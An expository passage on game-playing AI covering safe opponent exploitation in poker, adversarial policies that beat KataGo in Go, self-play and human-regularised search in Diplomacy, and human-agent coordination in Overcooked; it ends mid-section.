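A restricted response can still lose up to its exploitability on every hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that in a repeated game, a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee at least the value of the game on average over the match. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

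The method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lose even against an equilibrium policy that makes no attempt to exploit them. The agent keeps a running balance. After each round, it adds its policy's average payoff against the opponent's action and subtracts the value of the game. The agent may switch from equilibrium to another policy only when that policy's exploitability is no greater than the balance.

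For example, the contest with the extra column C in the previous section has a value of 5, and the safe mix earns 5 against columns A and B but about 8.67 against column C. Suppose the opponent plays C in the first round. The balance rises from 0 to 3.67. The agent now predicts column A, against which row A would earn 10. But row A earns 0 against column B, so its exploitability is 5, which exceeds the balance, and the agent has to wait. If the opponent plays C again, the balance reaches 7.33, which is enough for the agent to play row A.

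If the prediction is wrong and the opponent plays column B in the third round, the agent earns 0 and its balance falls to 2.33, so it returns to the safe mix. Its average total over the three rounds is 17.33, which is more than the game's three-round value of 15. If the opponent had played column A, the agent would have earned 10 and its balance would have risen to 12.33. The agent could also have used the first gift immediately by playing row A with probability 7/9 instead of 1, since the exploitability of that mix is exactly 3.67.

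The agent calculates the balance from average payoffs so that it doesn't mistake a lucky card for a gift. In poker, the average also depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards. Jeary and Turrini describe a version that assumes the agent sees the opponent's cards after each hand. In this version, the agent calculates the balance as if the opponent would have made the most damaging moves in every situation that did not arise.

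Safe exploitation is impossible without gifts. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, an opponent who always plays rock still breaks even on average against an even mix of the three moves. That opponent gives no gifts, so the balance stays at zero and a player who follows the rule strictly can never switch to paper. The same problem arises in the contest without column C.

Allowing a small fixed loss removes most of this restriction. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) considers a fair zero-sum game that lasts T rounds. Standard learning algorithms can win an amount proportional to T from an opponent who plays badly, but they can also lose an amount that grows with √T. The paper shows that a player can keep the possible loss below a constant, however long the game lasts, and still win in proportion to T from such an opponent.

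### Checking a policy before playing it

The most recent of these methods, from Li and Huang's July 2026 preprint *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, works directly on the finished policy. Li and Huang study opponents who deviate slightly from equilibrium in many situations without making any single obvious blunder. Two simple approaches do poorly against such opponents. An all-or-nothing rule plays the equilibrium policy, occasionally tests a suspected weakness, and switches to a full best response once the tests prove profitable. It never switched against any of 12 such opponents in matches of 800 hands, and it kept losing chips on its tests. A schedule that played a best response to its model straight away fell to −0.66 chips per hand against one opponent because it relied on the model too early.

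Li and Huang's main test game is Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and 288 distinguishable decision situations. Their agent starts with an equilibrium policy and groups the opponent's decisions into 12 types, such as decisions made with a pair when facing a raise. For each type, it compares how often the opponent takes each action with how often an equilibrium player would. It uses confidence sequences, ranges of plausible frequencies that remain valid however often the agent checks them. Under some simplifying assumptions about the data, the chance of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%.

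The agent treats an opponent's frequency as a weakness only if the whole range for that frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation within the range. In all other situations, it assumes equilibrium play. For example, if equilibrium players call 40% of the time in some situation and the opponent's range is 55% to 70%, the agent assumes the opponent calls 55% of the time.

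At six points in the match, the agent computes restricted responses to this model, in the form Johanson and Bowling introduced. Before playing one, it calculates how much a perfectly informed opponent could win against the complete policy in the original game. If that amount exceeds a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent discards the policy and tries a lower p. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so its result is correct even if the model is badly wrong. An error in the model can lead the agent to choose an unprofitable policy, but the policy's expected loss can't exceed the budget by more than a small numerical error.

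The gain available within the budget varied by opponent. Against one who deviated strongly by calling too often, setting p = 0.5 captured 46% of the available gain at 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. Li and Huang calculated this with an exact model of the opponent, which a real agent would not have. Against a mild deviator, almost no gain was available within the budget.

The main comparison used models learned during play against 24 scripted opponents. Gains are in chips per hand above the value of the game, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

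| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | not certified |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule but only 18% of what perfect knowledge would have earned. The coin toss gained slightly more but exceeded the budget by a factor of almost 14. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 did nearly as well as the new method and stayed within the budget, but had no guarantee of doing so, which suggests that the check contributes more to safety than to profit. In a smaller test, fixing p at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248.

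The budget made a large difference against opponents who tried to deceive the agent. One showed an obvious weakness, then switched to the best response once the agent began to exploit it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, while a version with the same detector but no budget lost 1.25. The same defence would limit the damage from Ganzfried and Sun's poker player who begins conservatively and later turns aggressive.

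The guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the agent may lose up to its budget on every hand even if it has received no gifts. Its worst-case expected loss is 120 chips over 800 hands. The method also needs a lot of data. Among the 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations, a version of the detector suited to longer matches found a weakness it could act on in one opponent after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

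These games are small enough for a computer to solve completely. An exact worst-case check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but no comparable calculation is available for full-scale poker. Li and Huang leave approximate checks to future work. The results were similar in a small version of Liar's Dice, where the method gained 5.8 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule. In a Leduc game with five card ranks instead of three, the average gain was only 0.008 chips per hand. Three opponents in that game made blunders that a perfectly informed player could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand, but the situations arose so rarely that the agent gained nothing from them.

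### When the fallback is sound

All of these methods need a safe policy to return to, and in a large game that policy may have weaknesses. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict because even a policy that doesn't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable. Jeary and Turrini adapt safe exploitation by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's approximate policy. The agent is then no worse off than if it had never tried to exploit its opponent, but the guarantee is weak if that policy is weak. A trained program can be much further from equilibrium than its results suggest, as happened in Go.

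If an agent has a true equilibrium policy to fall back on, its designer can limit the loss from a wrong opponent model to forgone gains. The agent plays the equilibrium policy until it has reason to deviate, risks only what the opponent has already given away, and goes back to equilibrium when the model fails. It gives up little by going back because the equilibrium policy secures the full value of the game.

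## Go: a weak program that beats a much stronger one

Even a very strong player can lose to an opponent who plays badly if it doesn't follow an equilibrium policy. Researchers have demonstrated this by training programs, called adversarial policies, solely to beat one particular opponent. Some of these programs lose even to novices.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversarial policies for contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and another humanoid tries to block it. The runner had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and its normal opponent won 47% of their games. An adversarial policy trained for only 20 million steps won 86%. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

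When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial policy. Hiding the position hurt the runner against the normal opponent, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The runner had therefore been losing to the adversarial policy because of how it reacted to seeing its opponent, not because the opponent blocked well.

These robots were not very capable, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Go is a harder test because its best programs play far better than any human.

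### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. Each tries to control more of the board, and captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

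In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Because KataGo's policy was fixed, the attacker only had to find the best response to it.

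The attacker began with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program would use its own network. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo. As its win rate improved, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

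The first successful attacker induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a second attacker, which used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker did not rely on early passing, and it also beat the original KataGo:

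| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour to make a single move on high-end consumer hardware.

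Ordinary players had little trouble with the attacker. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on an online Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. This test was limited because the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it had a wrong model of every human it played. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have won it many more games.

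### The ring of stones

The attacker usually starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of connected stones, which the attacker then gradually surrounds from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the group inside or by breaking out, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before it loses the whole ring.

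In one analysed game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74 and completed the trap at move 189. Until then, KataGo had simple moves that would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin. According to the analysis, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found them.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge groups that form a closed loop, which are normally very rare. A test on individual positions supports his suggestion. Changing the colour of a single stone can break the loop without affecting which groups are safe or which move is best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

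More search helps KataGo only up to a point. The researchers took ten positions from games against an earlier, weaker attacker, each from the last point at which KataGo could still win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The final attacker set deeper traps, and in five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

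### Two meanings of "suboptimal"

The guarantee for zero-sum games covers only equilibrium policies, so these results do not contradict it. An equilibrium player that took black and white equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games against the attacker at 4,096 visits, so its policy is far from equilibrium. The attacker's win rate is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more often.

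An opponent can be "suboptimal" against good players in general or against the particular player it faces. The attacker is a poor Go player in general but close to a best response to KataGo. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Similarly, in Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player who always shows paper loses every game to one who always shows scissors, but no policy does better against a player who always shows rock.

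The claim that a suboptimal opponent can only help is true for any player if "suboptimal" means falling short of a best response to that player, because the player then gets more than a best response would allow. If it means weak in general, the claim holds only for a player with an equilibrium policy.

General skill can even make a player more vulnerable to a particular opponent. At one stage of training, the attacker consistently beat the newest KataGo network when KataGo played without search, but won less often against a much earlier network. The researchers' analysis suggests that the early network, like human beginners, made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and that some of them happened to save its stones, though it saw the traps no better than the newest network did.

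The attacker's own modelling errors also contributed to some of its losses. In four of ten losses that the researchers examined, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo escape. In some of these cases, it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, because its prediction did not account for KataGo's search.

### Why self-play stops short of equilibrium

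Self-play can fail to converge even in tiny games. In experiments with Rock, Paper, Scissors, *GARIP* (2026) found that a simple form of self-play spirals away from the even mix of the three moves. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, in two-player zero-sum games, one family of modified methods gets close to equilibrium in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states. Go has about 10¹⁷² states, so the proof offers no practical assurance there.

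Training can also settle in what Gleave and colleagues call a local equilibrium, where neither copy gains from a small change to its policy. A very different policy might still beat both, but self-play is unlikely to find it if every step towards it loses games, as playing like a novice would. The attacker avoided this problem because it started from a random network and earned its reward only by beating KataGo.

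A self-play program therefore practices mostly in positions that its own copies reach. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to correct weaknesses that are easy to find. The remaining weaknesses can be serious without causing the program to lose many games against its copies.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

The most direct defence is to train the program on the attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

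In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings.

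All three defences failed against attackers trained specifically to beat them:

| Defended program | Renewed attack | Attacker's win rate (program's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
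| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

The attackers of KataGo in this table needed between 5% and 26% as much computation as the programs they beat. The transformer's attacker used more computation in total than the transformer, but most of it went into the original ring attacker.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, shows a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then tries to recapture but cannot, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives.

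The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won most of its games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. Training also worked well against attacks that didn't change, and after nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. However, this version also lost 66% of its games to the original, undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, so the training seems to have made it somewhat weaker at ordinary play.

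A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may be more resistant. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and reduced the probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, which is an easier test than facing an attacker trained against the new network.

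The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely one. But a lack of practice with rings cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo played 18% of its training games against ring attackers during the nine rounds and still misjudged new variants, which looked only slightly different to humans. The network must also have generalised poorly from the rings it did see. An amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

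Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or using methods designed to approach equilibrium. One such method, DeepNash, has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go's. It is still unknown whether DeepNash would remove the ring weakness in Go.

### How often such opponents arise

A defender of self-play could reply, with good evidence, that these opponents rarely arise by chance. Gleave and colleagues found that opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games in the runner's contest and in simulated sumo wrestling, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the trained robots. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before them.

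This may explain how self-play programs can be so exploitable and still beat human experts. Experts try to win by playing well, which tends to produce positions like those the program trained on. They have little reason to spend the opening building a group that looks dead. A program's record against experts is therefore good evidence of how it will do against other people who play normally, but weak evidence of how close it is to equilibrium.

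An opponent can sometimes exploit a weakness by chance. In a simulated penalty shootout, the random and limp opponents won between 30% and 50% of their games against some of the trained robots. Opponents in any contest also have a reason to look for weaknesses, and they need to find one only once. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

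Other people have since used the ring attack against several leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that training attackers may be an important way to find such weaknesses before someone exploits them. Researchers have also tested a Diplomacy program this way.

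## Diplomacy: the same training method with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy normally has seven players, but a popular two-player version keeps the same map and rules for moving and winning. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA on each version by self-play, without any human games. DORA beat top human players in the two-player game, but in the seven-player game it earned less than an equal share of the points against programs that had learned from people. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether self-play's success depends on having only one opponent, although the two versions differ in more than the number of players.

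### Orders that have to match

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. In the full game, each player starts with three or four centres and as many units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, all players secretly write one order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, support another unit or help carry an army across water.

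All units are equally strong, so a unit needs support to dislodge another that holds its ground. In an example from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an army in Marseille supports an army moving from Paris to Burgundy. The support order specifies both the unit and its destination, so the support is wasted if the army in Paris goes somewhere else or a different army attacks Burgundy. Players can also support each other's units, but then the two players must write matching orders without seeing each other's.

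All the programs in this section play "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot exchange messages. Players can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance.

An outright winner takes the whole score. In a draw, the researchers usually divide it in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres, so players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would receive 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the seven-player game is zero-sum once we subtract an equal share of 14.3% from each score. But two neighbours who attack a third share an interest while their alliance lasts, and each depends on the other's orders. With seven players, an equilibrium policy no longer protects the player who follows it.

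### How DORA learns

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn. DORA uses one neural network to propose 50 plausible combinations for each player, and another to estimate the final scores from any position. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn alone, using the estimated scores as payoffs. It plays its own strategy from that equilibrium, and both networks learn from the result. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of this method, which considers every legal action, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they have no such proof for seven players.

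If the network never proposes a strong reply, DORA has a wrong model of its opponent. In one two-player game, an agent playing France had an army deep in Austrian territory and rated its position highly, because none of the Austrian actions it had considered could trap the army. Human players soon saw that two of the more than four million possible actions could trap it. The agent had also blocked its own army's retreat. To find such actions, DORA makes small changes to actions that already look good and keeps any change that improves on them, and the final version found the trap.

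### Two players: better than people, but exploitable

Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players of the two-player version, France against Austria, to play DORA. Five accepted, including the player ranked first on a popular Diplomacy website. All five were allowed unlimited practice games beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for a raw average of 87% over 26 games.

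The researchers also calculated an average score of 78% with some of the luck removed. DORA often chooses its action at random from several candidates so that opponents can't predict it. After each turn, they compared the estimated value of the chosen action with the average value of the actions DORA might have chosen, given what the opponent did. They subtracted the difference from the final score. By this measure, DORA had been somewhat lucky, but it still won far more than half the points.

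Programs trained to exploit DORA did much better against it than people did. The strongest started with copies of DORA's networks, continued training while DORA stayed fixed, and won 90.5% of its games. When DORA also searched for extra actions during play, the exploiter still won 85.8%. Like KataGo, DORA was therefore far from equilibrium despite its results against people.

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a fixed program is particularly easy to exploit in a game with simultaneous moves. To be safe, a player has to mix its actions in the right proportions, while an exploiter only has to find a good reply to the proportions its opponent uses.

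### Seven players: one against six

For the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another and recorded the lone copy's score, then swapped the roles. If the two programs are equally good and play well together, the lone copy should score about 14.3% in both tests. A lone copy that scores well above this can profit from playing among copies of the other program.

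DORA's main opponent was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). SearchBot starts from a policy trained to imitate people in 46,148 games and improves on it by computing an approximate equilibrium for the current turn. It scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people, which placed it in the top 2% of players on the website where it played.

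| Lone program | The other six | Lone program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| First DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | First DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows come from separate training runs of the same method with different random seeds. The player from each run did badly among six copies of the player from the other. A difference in skill alone doesn't explain this, because the better player should have scored at least 14.3% among copies of the worse one.

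One would expect this if the runs had settled near different equilibria. When six players follow one equilibrium, the seventh cannot gain by departing from it and may lose heavily, even with a policy that works well in another equilibrium. For example, two allies can take a province if either one attacks and the other supports, but they fail if both attack or both support. A program that has played only with copies of itself has learned only the arrangement those copies use.

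The low scores do not prove that either run reached an equilibrium, and a lone player's score among six copies of one program does not measure general skill. Gray and colleagues had expert players, including the winner of the 2017 world championship, take turns as the one person among six SearchBots. The experts averaged 5.7% in those games, but 39.1% among six copies of DipNet, an earlier program that imitates human play without searching.

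DORA did somewhat better among people than among SearchBots, but it was no longer superhuman. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament where each game had one program and six people. A retrained DORA averaged 13% over 50 games.

Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games from this tournament without knowing which program had played them. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". As Turkey, it repeatedly behaved as if Russia would not attack. Another expert noticed that DORA attacked too many players at once, without accounting for them turning against it.

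### What else changed between the two versions

The number of players affects the computation as well as the theory. With 50 candidate actions each, two players have 2,500 joint actions on a turn and seven have about 780 billion. DORA can calculate two-player payoffs exactly but has to estimate seven-player payoffs from samples. Seven-player games are also four to five times as long, and each equilibrium calculation takes about three times as many operations, so the same amount of computation allows much less practice. To save time, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) used a smaller network for seven players and added an extra stage of training without the search for new actions. DORA also faced people in the two-player tests but programs in the original seven-player tests.

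Some of these differences might explain why DORA was weaker with seven players, but they do not easily explain the pattern of its results. An undertrained program should also be vulnerable when it fills six of the seven seats, yet a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, compared with 49.4% against six DipNets. The two DORA runs were also incompatible with each other despite using the same method. The small network was not the main problem either, since the DORA retrained in 2022 had a network as large as the original two-player version's and still scored only 13% among people.

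The researchers do not report how separately trained DORAs perform against each other in the two-player game, which would be a useful control. If incompatible equilibria cause the low scores with seven players, two such programs should not both do badly in the two-player game. In fact, they cannot both do badly, because one wins whatever the other loses.

### Starting from human play

If self-play can settle into many equilibria, its starting point may determine which one it finds. In the 2021 experiments, Bakhtin and colleagues also started some programs from networks trained on human games. In the most successful version, the candidate actions during self-play always came from the original human-imitation network, so training could not drift towards actions that people would hardly consider. The table gives each program's score when it played alone against six SearchBots.

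| Program | Training updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, no human data | 600,000 | 11.0% |
| Human start, proposals change during training | 100,000 | 20.5% |
| Human start, proposals change during training | 300,000 | 18.6% |
| Human start, proposals fixed | 50,000 | 36.3% |
| Human start, proposals fixed | 100,000 | 34.3% |
| Human start, proposals fixed | 300,000 | 28.4% |

The newer network design was not responsible for the gain. A version of SearchBot retrained with it scored 13.9%, almost exactly an equal share.

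More self-play made the human-start programs worse when they played among these opponents. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that DORA only needed more training. Paquette and colleagues had earlier seen a similar decline when they trained DipNet further by self-play. After that training, DipNet supported other players' units slightly more often, but the proportion of those supports that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

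Starting from human data does not make a program compatible with every partner. The best program that started this way scored 3.2% in games with six DORAs, and a lone DORA scored 2.2% in games with six copies of that program. The program seems to have reached an equilibrium closer to SearchBot's because of the human data.

Gray and colleagues found more direct evidence that a shared starting point helps. They ran SearchBot's equilibrium calculation twice for the same turn, independently but starting from the same human-imitation policy, and averaged the two resulting policies. The average was about as close to equilibrium as either policy alone. If the two runs had led to incompatible equilibria, the average should have been much further from equilibrium.

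### Penalising departures from human play

A human start influences a program only at the beginning of training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that keeps the influence in place. Each player i maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's ordinary payoff, πᵢ is its policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the others, and τᵢ is a policy trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

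D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)].

The sum runs over all available actions a. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and becomes large if the agent often chooses actions that people almost never choose.

The weight λ sets the price of departing from human play. At λ = 0, the agent simply maximises its payoff, and as λ grows, its policy approaches pure imitation. If the others' policies are fixed and action a has an average payoff of Q(a), the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to

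τ(a) × exp[Q(a)/λ].

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, but the second would earn 0.01 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the second action about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for people. With λ = 0.001, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. If the two actions earn the same, the agent keeps the human proportions at any positive λ. For an agent that only maximises its payoff, the two actions would then be equally good, so agents from separate training runs can easily end up choosing different actions.

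Jacob and colleagues prove that under this penalty, piKL approaches an approximate equilibrium in a two-player contest, with an error bound proportional to λ. A larger λ therefore makes the agent more human-like but weakens its protection against an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

In seven-player Diplomacy, a moderate penalty improved the agent's predictions of human play without weakening its play. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.001, it slightly outperformed search without a penalty on both measures. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders correctly, and the best human-start program predicted 37.8%.

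Jacob and colleagues also ran games in which they filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. Some played like people and others searched for equilibria, so an agent faced a mix of opponents instead of six identical players. With λ = 0.001, piKL averaged 32.9%, and the same kind of search without a penalty averaged 31.3%. Each average had a standard error of 0.7 points, so this is weak evidence that the penalty made the agent stronger.

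### Modelling people without playing exactly like them

The 2022 program, Diplodocus, applies the penalty during self-play as well as during games. When it computes an equilibrium for a turn, it assumes each player's λ may be anything from 0.0001, which is close to pure payoff maximisation, to 0.1, which is close to imitation. After the first turn, it chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001. It therefore expects fairly human behaviour from others while playing almost entirely for its own score.

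Playing a best response to the imitation policy would be simpler, but that policy makes more serious mistakes than people do, and a best response can come to rely on them. Gray and colleagues had tested a program that plays a best response on each turn. It scored 69.3% against six copies of the policy it was modelling, where SearchBot scored 52.7%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots. Best responses in poker failed in the same way against opponents that did not match their model.

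The 2022 tournament compared BRBot, a trained best response, with DORA and two versions of Diplodocus. Sixty-two people played in 200 games, knowing that one player in each game was a program but not which one. Each program played 50 games. The ranking below uses Elo ratings, which here adjust for the strength of the opposition and the starting position, and covers all 43 participants who played at least five games.

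| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

In training, Diplodocus-High allowed for only moderate or strong penalties for departing from human habits, while Diplodocus-Low also allowed for players who almost ignore those habits. Both did about twice as well as DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The advantage over BRBot was larger against a varied population of programs, where the two versions averaged 28% and 29% and BRBot averaged 18%.

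The improvement depended on training with the penalty. Adding the new search only during games, to networks trained purely by imitation, did not improve the score against the population of programs. DORA and a human-start program, which trained without a penalty, moved steadily away from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High, which trained with one, became stronger and still predicted people's orders well.

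All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", and another called it "very weak". The expert who found Diplodocus-High good at forming alliances also noticed that it often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player declined. Training on about 46,000 human games had taught it how people usually cooperate, but it could still misjudge which neighbours were willing to cooperate.

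## Overcooked: agents trained with themselves, then paired with people

*Overcooked* is a common-payoff game throughout, unlike Diplomacy, where alliances are temporary. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version to test how well agents trained without people would work with people. Agents trained by self-play did badly with human partners, and those trained with a model of human play did better. Later experiments found the same weakness but suggest that much of it comes from a lack of practice in unfamiliar situations.

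### The task and the kitchens

Players make a soup by putting three onions in a pot, letting it cook for 20 time steps, pouring it into a dish and carrying it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At each step, a player can move one square, stand still or interact with the object in front of them. A game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens present different problems:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
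|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily block each other. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player has a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving. |
| Coordination Ring | The players move around a narrow loop and collide unless both go the same way. |
| Forced Coordination | One player can reach only the onions and dishes, the other only the pots and the serving counter. |
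| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter is faster than carrying them around it, but less obvious. |

### Separating a weak partner from a wrong expectation

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by two people. They split the recordings in half and used behaviour cloning to make a human model from each half. The agents had access to the first, the training model, during training. The second, the test model, stood in for an unfamiliar person.

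One group of agents, trained without human data, included self-play agents and agents from a population of three that trained with one another. A second group learned by reinforcement learning with the training model as a partner. In most kitchens, these human-model agents began with self-play, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let it do all the work.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the test model. They struggled even to match the training model's score when it played in their place. The human-model agents did considerably better.

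A low score with the test model could mean that the agent responded badly, or that no agent could score well with that partner. To distinguish these cases, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test model. Its score estimates the best that any agent could do with that partner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two self-play agents earn 200 points together, the gold standard earns 150 with the test model, and a self-play agent earns 70 with the test model. The self-play agent falls 130 points short of the expected 200. Of these, 50 reflect the test model's limited skill, because even an agent trained for this partner falls that far short. The other 80 are the self-play agent's regret. Both losses appeared in the experiment, where the gold standard earned less with the test model than self-play agents earned together, and self-play agents earned much less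 with the test model than the gold standard did.

The division is only approximate because both benchmarks come from trained agents, which may not play optimally. In one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with a human model outscored a pair of self-play agents, so the self-play pair had not reached the joint optimum. The regret may also arise because an agent expects the wrong behaviour from its partner, or because it never practised in the situations that such a partner creates.

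### A planner with the wrong human model

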